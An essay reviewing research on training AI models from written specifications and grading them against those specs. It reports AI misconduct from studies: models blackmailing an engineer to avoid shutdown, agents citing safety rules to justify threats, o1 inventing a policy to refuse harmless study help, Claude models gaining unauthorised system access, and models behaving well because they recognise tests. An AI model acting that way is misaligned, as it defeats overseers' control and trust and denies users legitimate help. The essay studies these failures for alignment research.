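In 2025, Anthropic published fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could protect itself or its goals by doing something wrong. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which finished pretraining before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so its pretraining data could not have included them. The main measure is the average rate of misconduct on three tests, which give the model a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4's rate was 22% before the training.

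Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misconduct to a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, while the tests gave the model tools and a task. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. Consistent with this, misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

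The researchers first tried training on scenarios that resembled the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of these, and a judge kept about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on these conversations reduced misconduct only to 15%.

Next, they put a short instruction about values in the generator's prompt and removed it before training, as in deliberative alignment. The best version told the model to be honest, admit uncertainty, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. With the same kind of filter, misconduct fell to about 3%, and more data lowered it to about 1%.

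The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but the value instruction made it explain its ethical reasons at greater length. The judge checked only whether the assistant had resisted, so it could not select for those explanations, and the generator's instructions mattered more here than the judge's filtering.

In the third dataset, the user faced the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to relax a rule that requires human approval for large automated defences. Claude wrote the questions from principles in its constitution and drafted answers with a relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. A new instance of Claude then read each conversation alongside that part and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios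 that resembled the tests.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with value instructions, filtered | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice without the revision of the questions | about 3 million | 2% |
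| Ethical advice without the revision of the answers | about 3 million | 19% |

### Sharing the text or sharing the test cases

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that looks for a wider range of misconduct. Training on test-like scenarios, even with 85 million tokens, did not improve the audit results as much as the test scores. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. It and the model trained on test-like scenarios did about equally well on the three tests, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have missed the difference.

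Training on data that resembles a test can do more harm than good, because the test stops revealing the misbehavior while most of it remains. Anthropic used such data for only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only supporting evidence.

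The advice results are encouraging for developers who reuse a spec. Claude could see the constitution when it planned the questions, drafted the answers and revised them, and Sonnet 4 then trained on the result. Blackmail became rarer even though the constitution doesn't describe the blackmail scenario. There would be little reason to expect this if the training had only taught Sonnet 4 to satisfy Claude's reading of the constitution. Using the same text at several stages of generation didn't prevent real improvement in other situations, whereas training on near-copies of the test cases mostly improved the test score.

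The advice data was not completely independent of the tests, though. It targeted the same general failing, but not the particular test scenarios. When the researchers asked Claude for principles to base the questions on, they also gave it a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was an AI's willingness to take extreme action in its own interests.

Training on the unrevised answers only improved the result from 22% to 19%, even though the generator already had part of the constitution in its prompt. Putting the text in the prompt was evidently not enough. The revision step added a second reading of the constitution and a second draft. The researchers report no version in which Claude revised the answers without the constitution, so some of the improvement may have come from the rewriting itself.

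A revision step can also add content that is missing from all of the generator's answers, which a filter can't do. If every answer to the widow were a refusal, a model rewriting one of them with the spec in view could add the next-of-kin advice, while a filter could only choose among the refusals. The study is therefore better evidence for using a spec to improve examples than for using it to accept or reject them.

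### Explaining the specification before demonstrating it

Examples show a model what to do but can leave the reason unclear. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two copies of a small Llama model. The researchers first trained one copy on documents that explained an assistant's cheese preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by attachment to America. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The first copy then preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second expressed more pro-America political opinions.

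Training of this kind, between pretraining and fine-tuning, is called midtraining. Li and colleagues then tried it against the sort of misconduct that Anthropic had found. Their spec on self-preservation explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on documents discussing the spec, and then on short conversations that complied with it. In the tests, the model worked as a company's email agent, learned from the messages that the company might replace it, and had a chance to leak data or endanger an employee.

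| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the spec training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a baseline built on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment. It leaves out reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how well the full method would have done. It still cut misconduct on Qwen3 by about three-quarters, even though the training contained only single exchanges and the tests involved long tasks with tools.

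The baseline also improved with more data. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the midtraining the same. On Qwen3, midtraining needed about a tenth as many examples to reach comparable results, but the baseline eventually caught up. Both methods ended close to zero, so a harder test would be needed to show whether midtraining still helps a model that has had plenty of training in reasoning about the spec. On Qwen2.5, midtraining kept a clear advantage.

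These tests are less independent of the spec than Anthropic's were of the constitution, because Li and colleagues wrote the spec to deal with self-preservation and then tested for misconduct motivated by it, though in a setting that was new to the models. The result is good evidence that what models learn from chat data can carry over to their work as agents, and weaker evidence that a spec improves conduct on matters it doesn't discuss.

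### Rules that models cite to justify harm

Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added enough detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both longer specs reduced misconduct.

Some models trained on the bare rules reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions, which the researchers call policy misuse. In a hypothetical case, an agent has a rule to protect customers' data and believes its replacement will be careless with that data. The agent threatens the manager in charge of the replacement and, in its reasoning, cites its duty to protect customers.

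On Qwen2.5, explaining the values cut policy misuse from 20% to 2%, while adding subrules cut it to 12%. On Qwen3, misuse fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules. Explanations make this kind of misreading harder, probably because the agent has to reconcile the threat with the rule's purpose as well as its wording.

A model can also misuse a policy to withhold harmless help. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported using a GPT-4o model to check 102,443 of o1's answers and chains of thought for deception. The GPT-4o model flagged 180, and in 91 of those o1 had invented a policy and left something out because of it. In one case, a user wanted help with a study plan for a university application. o1 reasoned from universities' warnings about AI and cheating that writing the plan would be "doping", and refused.

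Invented policies were rare, appearing in 0.09% of the answers, though a monitor looking for deception may have missed others. They show that a model trained to recall rules no longer in its prompt can also invent rules. Policy misuse is a greater danger to the training loop, because a judge that reads the reasoning and rewards citing the spec could accept an answer that cites a real rule but defeats its purpose.

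### Knowing the document and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, including imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Claude wrote each document with the constitution in its prompt, a second instance used the constitution to revise it, and a final step filtered out documents that scored poorly for consistency with the constitution. Training on these documents and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

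The researchers then tested how well these models could recall the constitution and how they answered open-ended questions about values. Across the experimental models, recall correlated highly with both the open-ended answers and the blackmail results. This resembles the evidence Cronbach and Meehl wanted for a test of anxiety. If a constitution test measured only memorised text, there would be no obvious reason for it to predict blackmail.

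Differences in the amount of training may explain at least some of the correlation, since the models had trained on different amounts of text and more training could improve every score separately. If the amount of training correlated at 0.9 with both the constitution score and avoiding blackmail, the two scores would correlate at $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ even if they had nothing else in common. Comparing models trained on equal amounts of different documents would better test whether the constitution score helps predict blackmail avoidance beyond the effect of the amount of training.

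Two further results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model can learn which values it is meant to have without adopting them. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. Reinforcement learning also improved factual recall without improving the open-ended alignment scores, for reasons the researchers say they don't fully understand.

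#### A charter for trading ships

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) separated knowledge from action more directly. Its models had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run, either by following a fictional charter with seven rules or by picking the most profitable ship. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

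The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones where the assistant chose profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation, the two models showed about the same knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to say they preferred rules to profit. A test made up of questions about the charter would not have detected the difference in their behavior.

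This is a reason to be cautious about relying on constitution tests, but a 2% error rate in filtered data would not necessarily ruin an ordinary model. Here, the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so the 164 were the only ones in fine-tuning that favoured either. In a normal spec pipeline, most examples should clearly support the spec. The danger is greatest when good and bad motives usually produce the same answer and the judge's few mistakes all favour the bad motive. Motives might overlap in this way when a refusal is both cautious and kind.

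Baines and colleagues also trained models on documents about all seven rules but fine-tuned them on examples of only five. The models followed those five almost perfectly. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a Gemma model. The improvement was smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them.

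Training carried over much less here than in the blackmail studies, possibly because the charter's rules for choosing ships are more arbitrary than a principle such as honesty, so knowing five of them helps less with the other two. The training method also mattered. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, on a different Gemma model without written reasoning, the charter documents raised compliance by only 8 points, compared with 34 with fine-tuning. A version with written reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose profit.

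#### Whether the effect lasts

Later training can also undo what a model has learned from documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from documents about values disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but they chose training environments that target harmlessness, which would push the model in the same direction as the documents.

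In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported mostly negative results from a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 fictional accounts of AIs behaving well, another on as many accounts of AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. The first version did best on multiple-choice questions close to the fictional accounts. On more realistic agent tasks, the three versions' average scores were indistinguishable.

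Blackmail was a partial exception. The version trained on good behaviour did better than the one trained on bad behaviour, but both did better than the version trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may have mattered more than whether the AIs in it behaved well. The accounts did not teach a spec, so these results count against the idea that any documents about good AIs are enough, but not against using documents that explain a developer's rules.

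Demonstrations may account for more of the benefit than documents do. *Model Spec Midtraining* found that training on either documents or demonstrations alone did not come close to the result of combining them. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, used the same two stages and reports that fine-tuning on synthetic conversations effectively made traits hold up in unfamiliar situations.

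### Deliberative alignment on outside benchmarks

OpenAI claimed from the start that deliberative alignment generalised strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios. The o1 system card compares o1 on several outside benchmarks with GPT-4o, an earlier model that did not reason before answering. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | What counts as success | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
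| OpenAI's own difficult requests | A safe answer under OpenAI policy | 0.713 | 0.92 |
| Toxic conversations from WildChat | A safe answer under OpenAI policy | 0.945 | 0.98 |
| XSTest | Helping with a harmless request | 0.924 | 0.94 |
| BBQ questions with a clear answer | The correct answer | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| BBQ questions without enough information | Answering "unknown" | 0.97 | 0.96 |

On StrongREJECT, OpenAI measured safety against the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. The o1 model did much better than GPT-4o, and OpenAI later reported scores of 0.97 for o1 and o3 and 0.96 for o4-mini. Its results on XSTest show that o1 did not achieve this by refusing everything. But o1 also differed from GPT-4o in its general ability to reason, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from training on the spec.

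The outside benchmarks were also less independent than they appear. For WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI picked the prompts with its own moderation tool, and an autograder checked the answers against OpenAI's policy, so any faults in the policy's wording could affect the grades.

BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, is different because its questions have an answer key. It also exposed a flaw that OpenAI's refusal tests would have missed. The earlier o1-preview scored 0.934 on OpenAI's difficult requests, slightly above o1, but when a BBQ question lacked enough information to answer, o1-preview recognised this only 63% of the time.

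An open version of the method had the same problem with its grader. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, one Llama Guard model filtered the training data, supplied the reward and judged the answers to three outside benchmarks. This judge should have favoured the trained models but still found unsafe answers, so those failures are fairly convincing. On many of the prompts they failed, the models answered safely in more than half of eight new attempts.

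The researchers traced the unsafe answers to the original models, before safety training. The trained model's internal representation of an answer tended to be closer to the original model's when the answer was unsafe. Generating eight answers and choosing the one whose representation was furthest from the original model's cut successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. Evidently, a model can learn to reason about safety rules and still keep some unsafe behavior from before that training.

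### Independent tests and independent graders

The grader's effect on the results depends on how much interpretation the grading requires. In the ship experiment, a program can check which ship the model chose. Identifying blackmail takes some interpretation, but a threatening email is still much easier to recognize than a failure to offer "a lawful alternative". It is therefore hard to attribute the sharp falls in blackmail to grader bias.

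The wider audits, which look for many kinds of misconduct, are more exposed to self-preference because companies usually have their own models grade them. In one of OpenAI's midtraining tests, for example, a second reasoning model checked the chain of thought for deception. If Claude graded the audit in *Teaching Claude Why*, it may have favoured answers resembling the careful ethical explanations that Claude had written for the advice dataset. Self-preference is unlikely to explain all of that dataset's advantage over test-like data, because Claude wrote the test-like data too. Regrading the same transcripts with another company's model would be an easy way to check.

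Changing the grader won't help if the model behaves well because it recognises a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discussed Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on misalignment tests because it recognised them as tests. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two released models trained on test-like scenarios, and this training could plausibly have made the tests easier to recognise.

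A model doesn't always mention that it suspects a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. They used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't mention it. A developer who reads only the answers and the written reasoning would count those cases as ordinary good behaviour.

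Unplanned incidents are a harsher test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security testing, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute reported. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic partly blames its own operational security. It also identifies two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second resembles the failing the advice dataset was meant to correct. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every new production model since Opus 4.5, so good results on the blackmail tests did not rule out similar misconduct elsewhere.

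Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not a measurement, and it isn't specifically about training from a spec. It is still worth taking seriously because the team investigates the causes of misbehaviour in Claude and has seen cases that the May experiments did not cover.

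## When the specification itself is wrong or unclear

A model that generalizes perfectly from its training will also apply the spec's mistakes to new situations. Even an accurate judge from another company can miss these mistakes (the error in the text, $T - B$) because it grades against the same document.

### Omission, conflict and ambiguity

Suppose the account-security spec has the clause "Explain how users can secure their own accounts." A woman writes that her ex-husband keeps turning up wherever she goes, and asks how to see who is logged in to her account. The generator lists the steps for signing out every other device and changing the password. The judge accepts this answer because it fully satisfies the clause. But signing him out will show him that she has noticed, and she may need to plan for that first. A good generator might mention the danger anyway, but the clause gives the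 judge no reason to prefer that answer, so the filter won't select for it.

A spec can also contradict itself. Suppose one clause is "Tell users everything they need to recover a locked account" and another is "Never describe how identity checks work." A man who can't get into his email asks which documents the provider will want. The generator tells him only to contact the provider. If the judge also prioritizes the second clause, it accepts the answer, and the trained model learns a priority that nobody chose. If the judge applies both clauses strictly, it rejects every possible answer, and the training data ends up with no examples on the topic.

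Some pipelines would hide flaws in the spec. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had one Qwen model write tasks, rubrics and answers, judge the answers against a spec, and train on the best of them. They dropped a prompt when none of its 16 answers fully satisfied the spec. That is sensible if the answers are bad, but it would also remove a prompt that exposed a contradiction in the spec. In a pilot for one baseline, the model wrote answers with the spec in its prompt, and every sampled answer passed the spec judge, so they left the filter out. The judge was the same model using the same spec, so the perfect pass rate can't show whether the spec was sound.

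A final example is the clause "Help parents manage their child's account," which was written with ten-year-olds in mind. A father wants to read the email of his 19-year-old daughter, who is away at university. The generator interprets "child" as a son or daughter of any age and explains how to get into her account. The judge interprets the word the same way and accepts the response.

A second judge could expose the ambiguity by taking "child" to mean a minor, and it might expose the contradiction by prioritizing recovery over secrecy. It would probably pass the answer about the ex-husband.

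### Contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* reports five contradictions in the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, a developer wants an automatic translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the model to transform text without comment when a program will read the output, but another requires it to point out false premises. In another, a user wants comments added to code that has a syntax error, and nothing else in the reply. The spec has one rule against leaving the error in place and another against fixing it.

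The five examples are not equally convincing. In one, a parent who has put a child at risk writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule allows the assistant to follow norms of politeness but doesn't require it, and another forbids flattery. A model that declines to flatter her breaks neither rule, so this looks more like uncertainty about where politeness ends than a conflict between the rules.

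These clashes were hard to find. The researchers split the spec into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and had Claude Opus 5 describe a concrete situation for each suspected clash and explain why nothing else in the document resolved it. This produced 13 candidates, five of which survived human review. Two versions of a simpler approach, giving the model the whole spec and asking for inconsistencies, produced 25 candidates, none of which survived. A judge in a training pipeline also has the spec in its prompt, but it is used to grade answers, so developers shouldn't count on it to detect clashes between rules.

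Testing rules on a case can reveal problems that reading them misses. In an example from *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), a paper on rules for AI-written code, two models had to name any existing rule that conflicted with a new one. Both missed a real conflict in all five attempts, while rerunning a recorded input exposed it immediately. The example covers only one conflict, and the models did better on rules that the researchers had written to oppose each other.

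### 300,000 difficult queries

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest search for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They started from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random, and had models write queries in which serving one value well meant compromising on the other. In one query, an internet company asks whether to charge poorer regions less. Each query also had versions in which the user already favoured one of the two values.

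Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. For each query, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and placed every answer on it. If $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$, the disagreement on query $x$ is

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\left(r_1^v, \ldots, r_{12}^v\right)$$

The researchers called disagreement high when $D$ was at least 1.5, which requires at least two models to differ by three or more points. Of more than 300,000 queries, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and over 70,000 produced wide disagreement across most of them. Every query was meant to be difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

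To link disagreement to the spec's wording, the researchers checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole spec and voted on whether each answer complied. An answer failed if the majority found it non-compliant or couldn't tell.

| Sample of 1,000 queries | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
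| Any query | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues pay most attention to the last column. If five models try different approaches and the judges reject them all, the spec may leave no acceptable answer. In a finer breakdown, the rate at which all five failed rose from 0.7% where OpenAI's models agreed most to 9.7% where they agreed least.

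I think this is weaker evidence of contradictions than it first appears. Failures of every kind were more common on the high-disagreement queries. Among queries where at least one model failed, all five failed 4.6% of the time in the general sample and 6.2% of the time where OpenAI's models disagreed, a difference that could easily be chance. Even at the highest level of disagreement, at least one of the five models gave an acceptable answer more than 90% of the time. The individual cases are more persuasive. For example, the rule to assume good intentions conflicts with safety rules when a risky question might come from a legitimate researcher.

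Another case shows an omission in the spec. A user in danger wanted to build a weapon for self-defence, and all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing, but the judges passed every response. A developer who filtered data with that spec would keep the curt refusals along with the useful ones.

#### How often the judges disagreed

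The three judges graded the same 5,000 answers against the same document. Claude flagged 48.1% of them as problematic, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two judges agreed between 67% and 77% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. The choice of judge could therefore change the result greatly. On the queries with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer.

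Zhang and colleagues examined examples and concluded that most of these splits came from different interpretations, not carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 judged this acceptable because nothing in the curriculum was false, while Claude judged that the omission itself broke the rules on accuracy. The spec's writers would have to decide which reading they meant, and a developer who used only one of these judges might never notice the ambiguity.

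### What agreement can hide

Suppose a clause has two readings, and two models each choose the first with probability $q$, independently. They will disagree with probability

$$2q(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.5$, two independent models disagree half the time, and a developer will soon notice. Two models from one family may share training data and habits, so they are likely to choose the same reading whatever $q$ is, and their agreement is very weak evidence that the clause is clear. Even independent models disagree less than 10% of the time if most models find one reading more natural and $q$ is 0.95, and the writers may have meant the other reading.

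Models from different companies seem to share some defaults. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, turned 56 principles from an earlier Claude constitution into rules and had five open models apply them to real conversations. On average, all five leaned towards broad readings over narrow ones. But for 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, the figure passed 85%. These figures can be high even when the models mostly agree, because one dissenter is enough. If each model independently departed from the common verdict 13% of the time, half of the conversations would lack a unanimous verdict.

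In their summary of the stress tests, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining and other parts of training also make models disagree. A split between judges is therefore a good reason to check a clause, but someone has to read it to tell whether it is at fault. Looking only for disagreement would also miss some conflicts within the spec. In the same study, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which fits the spec's rules on accuracy but goes against its rule about presenting views from anywhere on the spectrum.

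### Common faults in rubrics

Developers often turn a spec into rubrics for particular prompts, and this step can add new faults. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had experts criticise 85 rubrics from five collections until they stopped finding new kinds of fault, which left them with eight kinds. The table shows how common six of these were in rubrics written by people and by models.

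| Fault | Meaning | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Depends on a term such as "appropriate" with nothing to pin it down | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements or has no clear structure for scoring | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing, or is needlessly strict | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Missing criteria | Leaves out an expected requirement | 47.4% | 36.7% |
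| Low signal | Gives good and bad answers similar scores | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | Allows a top score without real improvement | 0.0% | 13.3% |

Vague wording was the most common fault in the model-written rubrics, while the human-written ones more often required the wrong thing, as the CPR clause did. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, and the two groups covered different tasks, so only the large differences are informative.

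Qi and colleagues also tested ways to find these faults automatically. In one, four models used the rubric to choose between answers, and the test measured how often they agreed. Each method was scored by F1, which combines the share of real faults it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Agreement scored 0.554 for misaligned or rigid rubrics and 0.585 for missing criteria. If these faults were as common in the test set as in the table, flagging every rubric would have scored about 0.54 and 0.58. Agreement between judges was almost useless for finding wrong or missing requirements, as we would expect if the judges all faithfully apply the same faulty text.

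Giving GPT-5.2 the list of faults and having it inspect the rubric directly worked better, scoring 0.750 and 0.686, but this method scored zero on hackable rubrics.

#### The gap between model-written and human-written rubrics

*RubricBench* measures how much such faults reduce grading accuracy. It has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with one that people preferred, and many of the losing answers are longer or better formatted. Seven judges graded the pairs with rubrics they had written themselves and then with human-written ones. They picked the preferred answer 47% to 60% of the time with their own rubrics and 73% to 85% with the human ones, a gain of 22 to 28 points for each judge. Newer models also had this gap. Gemini 3 Pro picked the preferred answer 57.3% of the time with no rubric, 60.4% with its own and 82.5% with a human one.

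The gap between model-written and human-written rubrics was widest for safety. With rubrics it wrote using one method, Gemini 3 Flash was right on 25.3% of the safety pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. With the human rubrics, which spelled out when a model should refuse, it was right on 91.3%. There were only about 80 safety pairs, but a result that far below chance suggests that the model's rubrics consistently rewarded the wrong answer.

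Another prompt was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards asking for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rejects an answer that asks for the rate and accepts one that assumes 3%. A generator given the model-written rubric would learn to invent a rate, and a judge given the same rubric would approve the answer.

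The gap is probably smaller in a spec pipeline. The models in *RubricBench* wrote their rubrics from the user's prompt alone, whereas a developer's model would also have a spec that covers refusals. The researchers also chose pairs of answers that would mislead a superficial judge. And because people wrote the human rubrics and also decided which answers were right, some of those rubrics' advantage may come from assumptions the two groups shared. People can also write bad rubrics, as the faults in the table show. For *RubricBench*, two people worked independently on each human rubric, followed by a senior reviewer and further checks.

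### A standard that people can read

Defenders of written specs can reasonably reply that we know about these faults because someone could read the text. A critic can point to the sentence about generic advice and propose a better one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes people, not the model, as the document's main audience. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and common reasons include reports of confusing language or unexpected behaviour.

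When a human rater prefers an answer offering condolences to one giving next-of-kin advice, the rating records the choice but usually not the reason. If thousands of raters share a mistaken idea about inheritance, it will affect the reward model, and there will be no written clause to correct. OpenAI has tried to recover such reasons in its work on collective alignment. After people ranked several answers, they rated six possible criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. This makes the standard much easier to inspect because it is now written down.

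A written specification helps the public predict a model's behaviour only to the extent that its text is specific. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the Constitutional AI researchers recognised that a principle such as doing what is good for humanity leaves its interpretation to the AI. The public can read that principle and still not know what the model will do. The article proposes adding cases from varied settings and cultures that people have already decided, which would give the principles meaning much as court rulings do for a statute.

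### Correcting the text or fitting it to the judge

He and colleagues propose rewriting rules to reduce disagreement. They give a judge model 12 different strategies borrowed from legal interpretation, and measure how far the resulting verdicts differ by their entropy,

$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of interpreters who reach verdict $y$. If six interpreters would help the father into his daughter's email and six would refuse, $D$ is 1 bit. Changing "child" to "child under 13" brings it down to 0. So does changing it to "son or daughter of any age". Entropy measures consistency, and both versions are perfectly consistent.

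The same thing can happen by accident when a developer revises a spec to fix problems found in its own tests. Suppose 80% of a set of answers do what the writers intended, the same 80% comply with the text, and the judge accepts 90% because it interprets "child" too broadly. The judge's reading error, $S - T$, is 10 points. If the developer then rewrites the clause to cover adult children, 90% of the answers comply, so the reading error falls to zero and $T - B$ rises from zero to 10 points. The judge now appears flawless, but the score is still 90% and the father still gets into his daughter's email.

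If the developer writes "child under 13" instead, and the judge follows the new wording, the score on those answers falls to 80%. A correction can also raise the score, as fixing the CPR clause would. OpenAI treats a mismatch between behaviour and the Model Spec as a bug and may resolve it by changing either one. That is reasonable when people have looked at the case and decided what they want, but it becomes circular if they change the text because the model and the judge already agree.

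*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a process at Cisco that mostly keeps these apart. Models from different companies label conversations for content such as harassment, and their disagreements show which parts of the definition need work. An AI drafts a change, but a person decides what the category should mean. One of the resulting definitions is more than 300 lines long. On conversations not used in the revisions, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent 22.9 times per 1,000 with a one-paragraph definition and 0.4 times per 1,000 with the full one.

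That is strong evidence that detail produces consistency, but weaker evidence that the definitions are right, because the researchers looked for faults mainly where models disagreed. On a separate benchmark, labels based on the full definition matched expert decisions more closely than labels based on the shorter ones. The researchers also found that most of the remaining disagreements they inspected were real ambiguities, with each model citing a different provision of the same document.

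To check whether a revision has removed a shared error, a developer needs people to decide the right answers before they see the judge's verdicts, as Guo and Wolfe did for their rubrics. Some of the cases should be new to the person editing the clause, because an exception for CPR would fix the example by the pool but leave the same fault in place for someone who is choking. The developer also has to regenerate the training examples, because the old ones still reflect the old clause.

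## The comparison that would settle the question

Researchers can measure how much of a model's score comes from reusing the spec by training several versions of the model that differ only in what the generator and the judge share. They would then compare the judge's verdicts with answers that people chose before seeing those verdicts.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some of what this comparison needs in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*. They trained open models to critique and revise their own answers against whatever principles appear in the prompt. They used 125 principles in training and tested on others, with GPT models as the training judges and Claude Opus 4.8 as the test judge. In a check with 162 paid annotators, the test judge preferred the trained model's answer in 91.3% of comparisons, and the majority of annotators preferred it in 85.3%.

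That six-point gap could be chance, and sharing a spec can't easily explain it, because the test used new principles and a judge from another company. If a developer found the same gap in an ordinary pipeline, the reused spec might not be the cause. To measure the effect of sharing the spec, researchers need a second set of models trained without sharing.

### Eight training arms

Two teams, working separately, each write a full spec from the same short statement of intent. For account security, the statement might read, "Help relatives deal with a dead person's accounts by lawful means, and help nobody break into an account." Team A might write that the model should offer "a lawful alternative", and Team B that it should explain how providers handle requests from next of kin. A third group writes the test prompts from the statement alone, because prompts based on either spec would favour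 the topics that team had thought of.

The researchers then vary the spec in the generator's prompt (A or B), the spec the filtering judge uses (A or B), and whether that judge comes from the generator's model family. This gives eight combinations, or arms. Each row of the table covers two arms, one for each kind of judge.

| Generation spec | Filter spec | Tested under spec A | Tested under spec B |
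|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Same text throughout | Text new to the pipeline |
| A | B | Matches generation only | Matches the filter only |
| B | A | Matches the filter only | Matches generation only |
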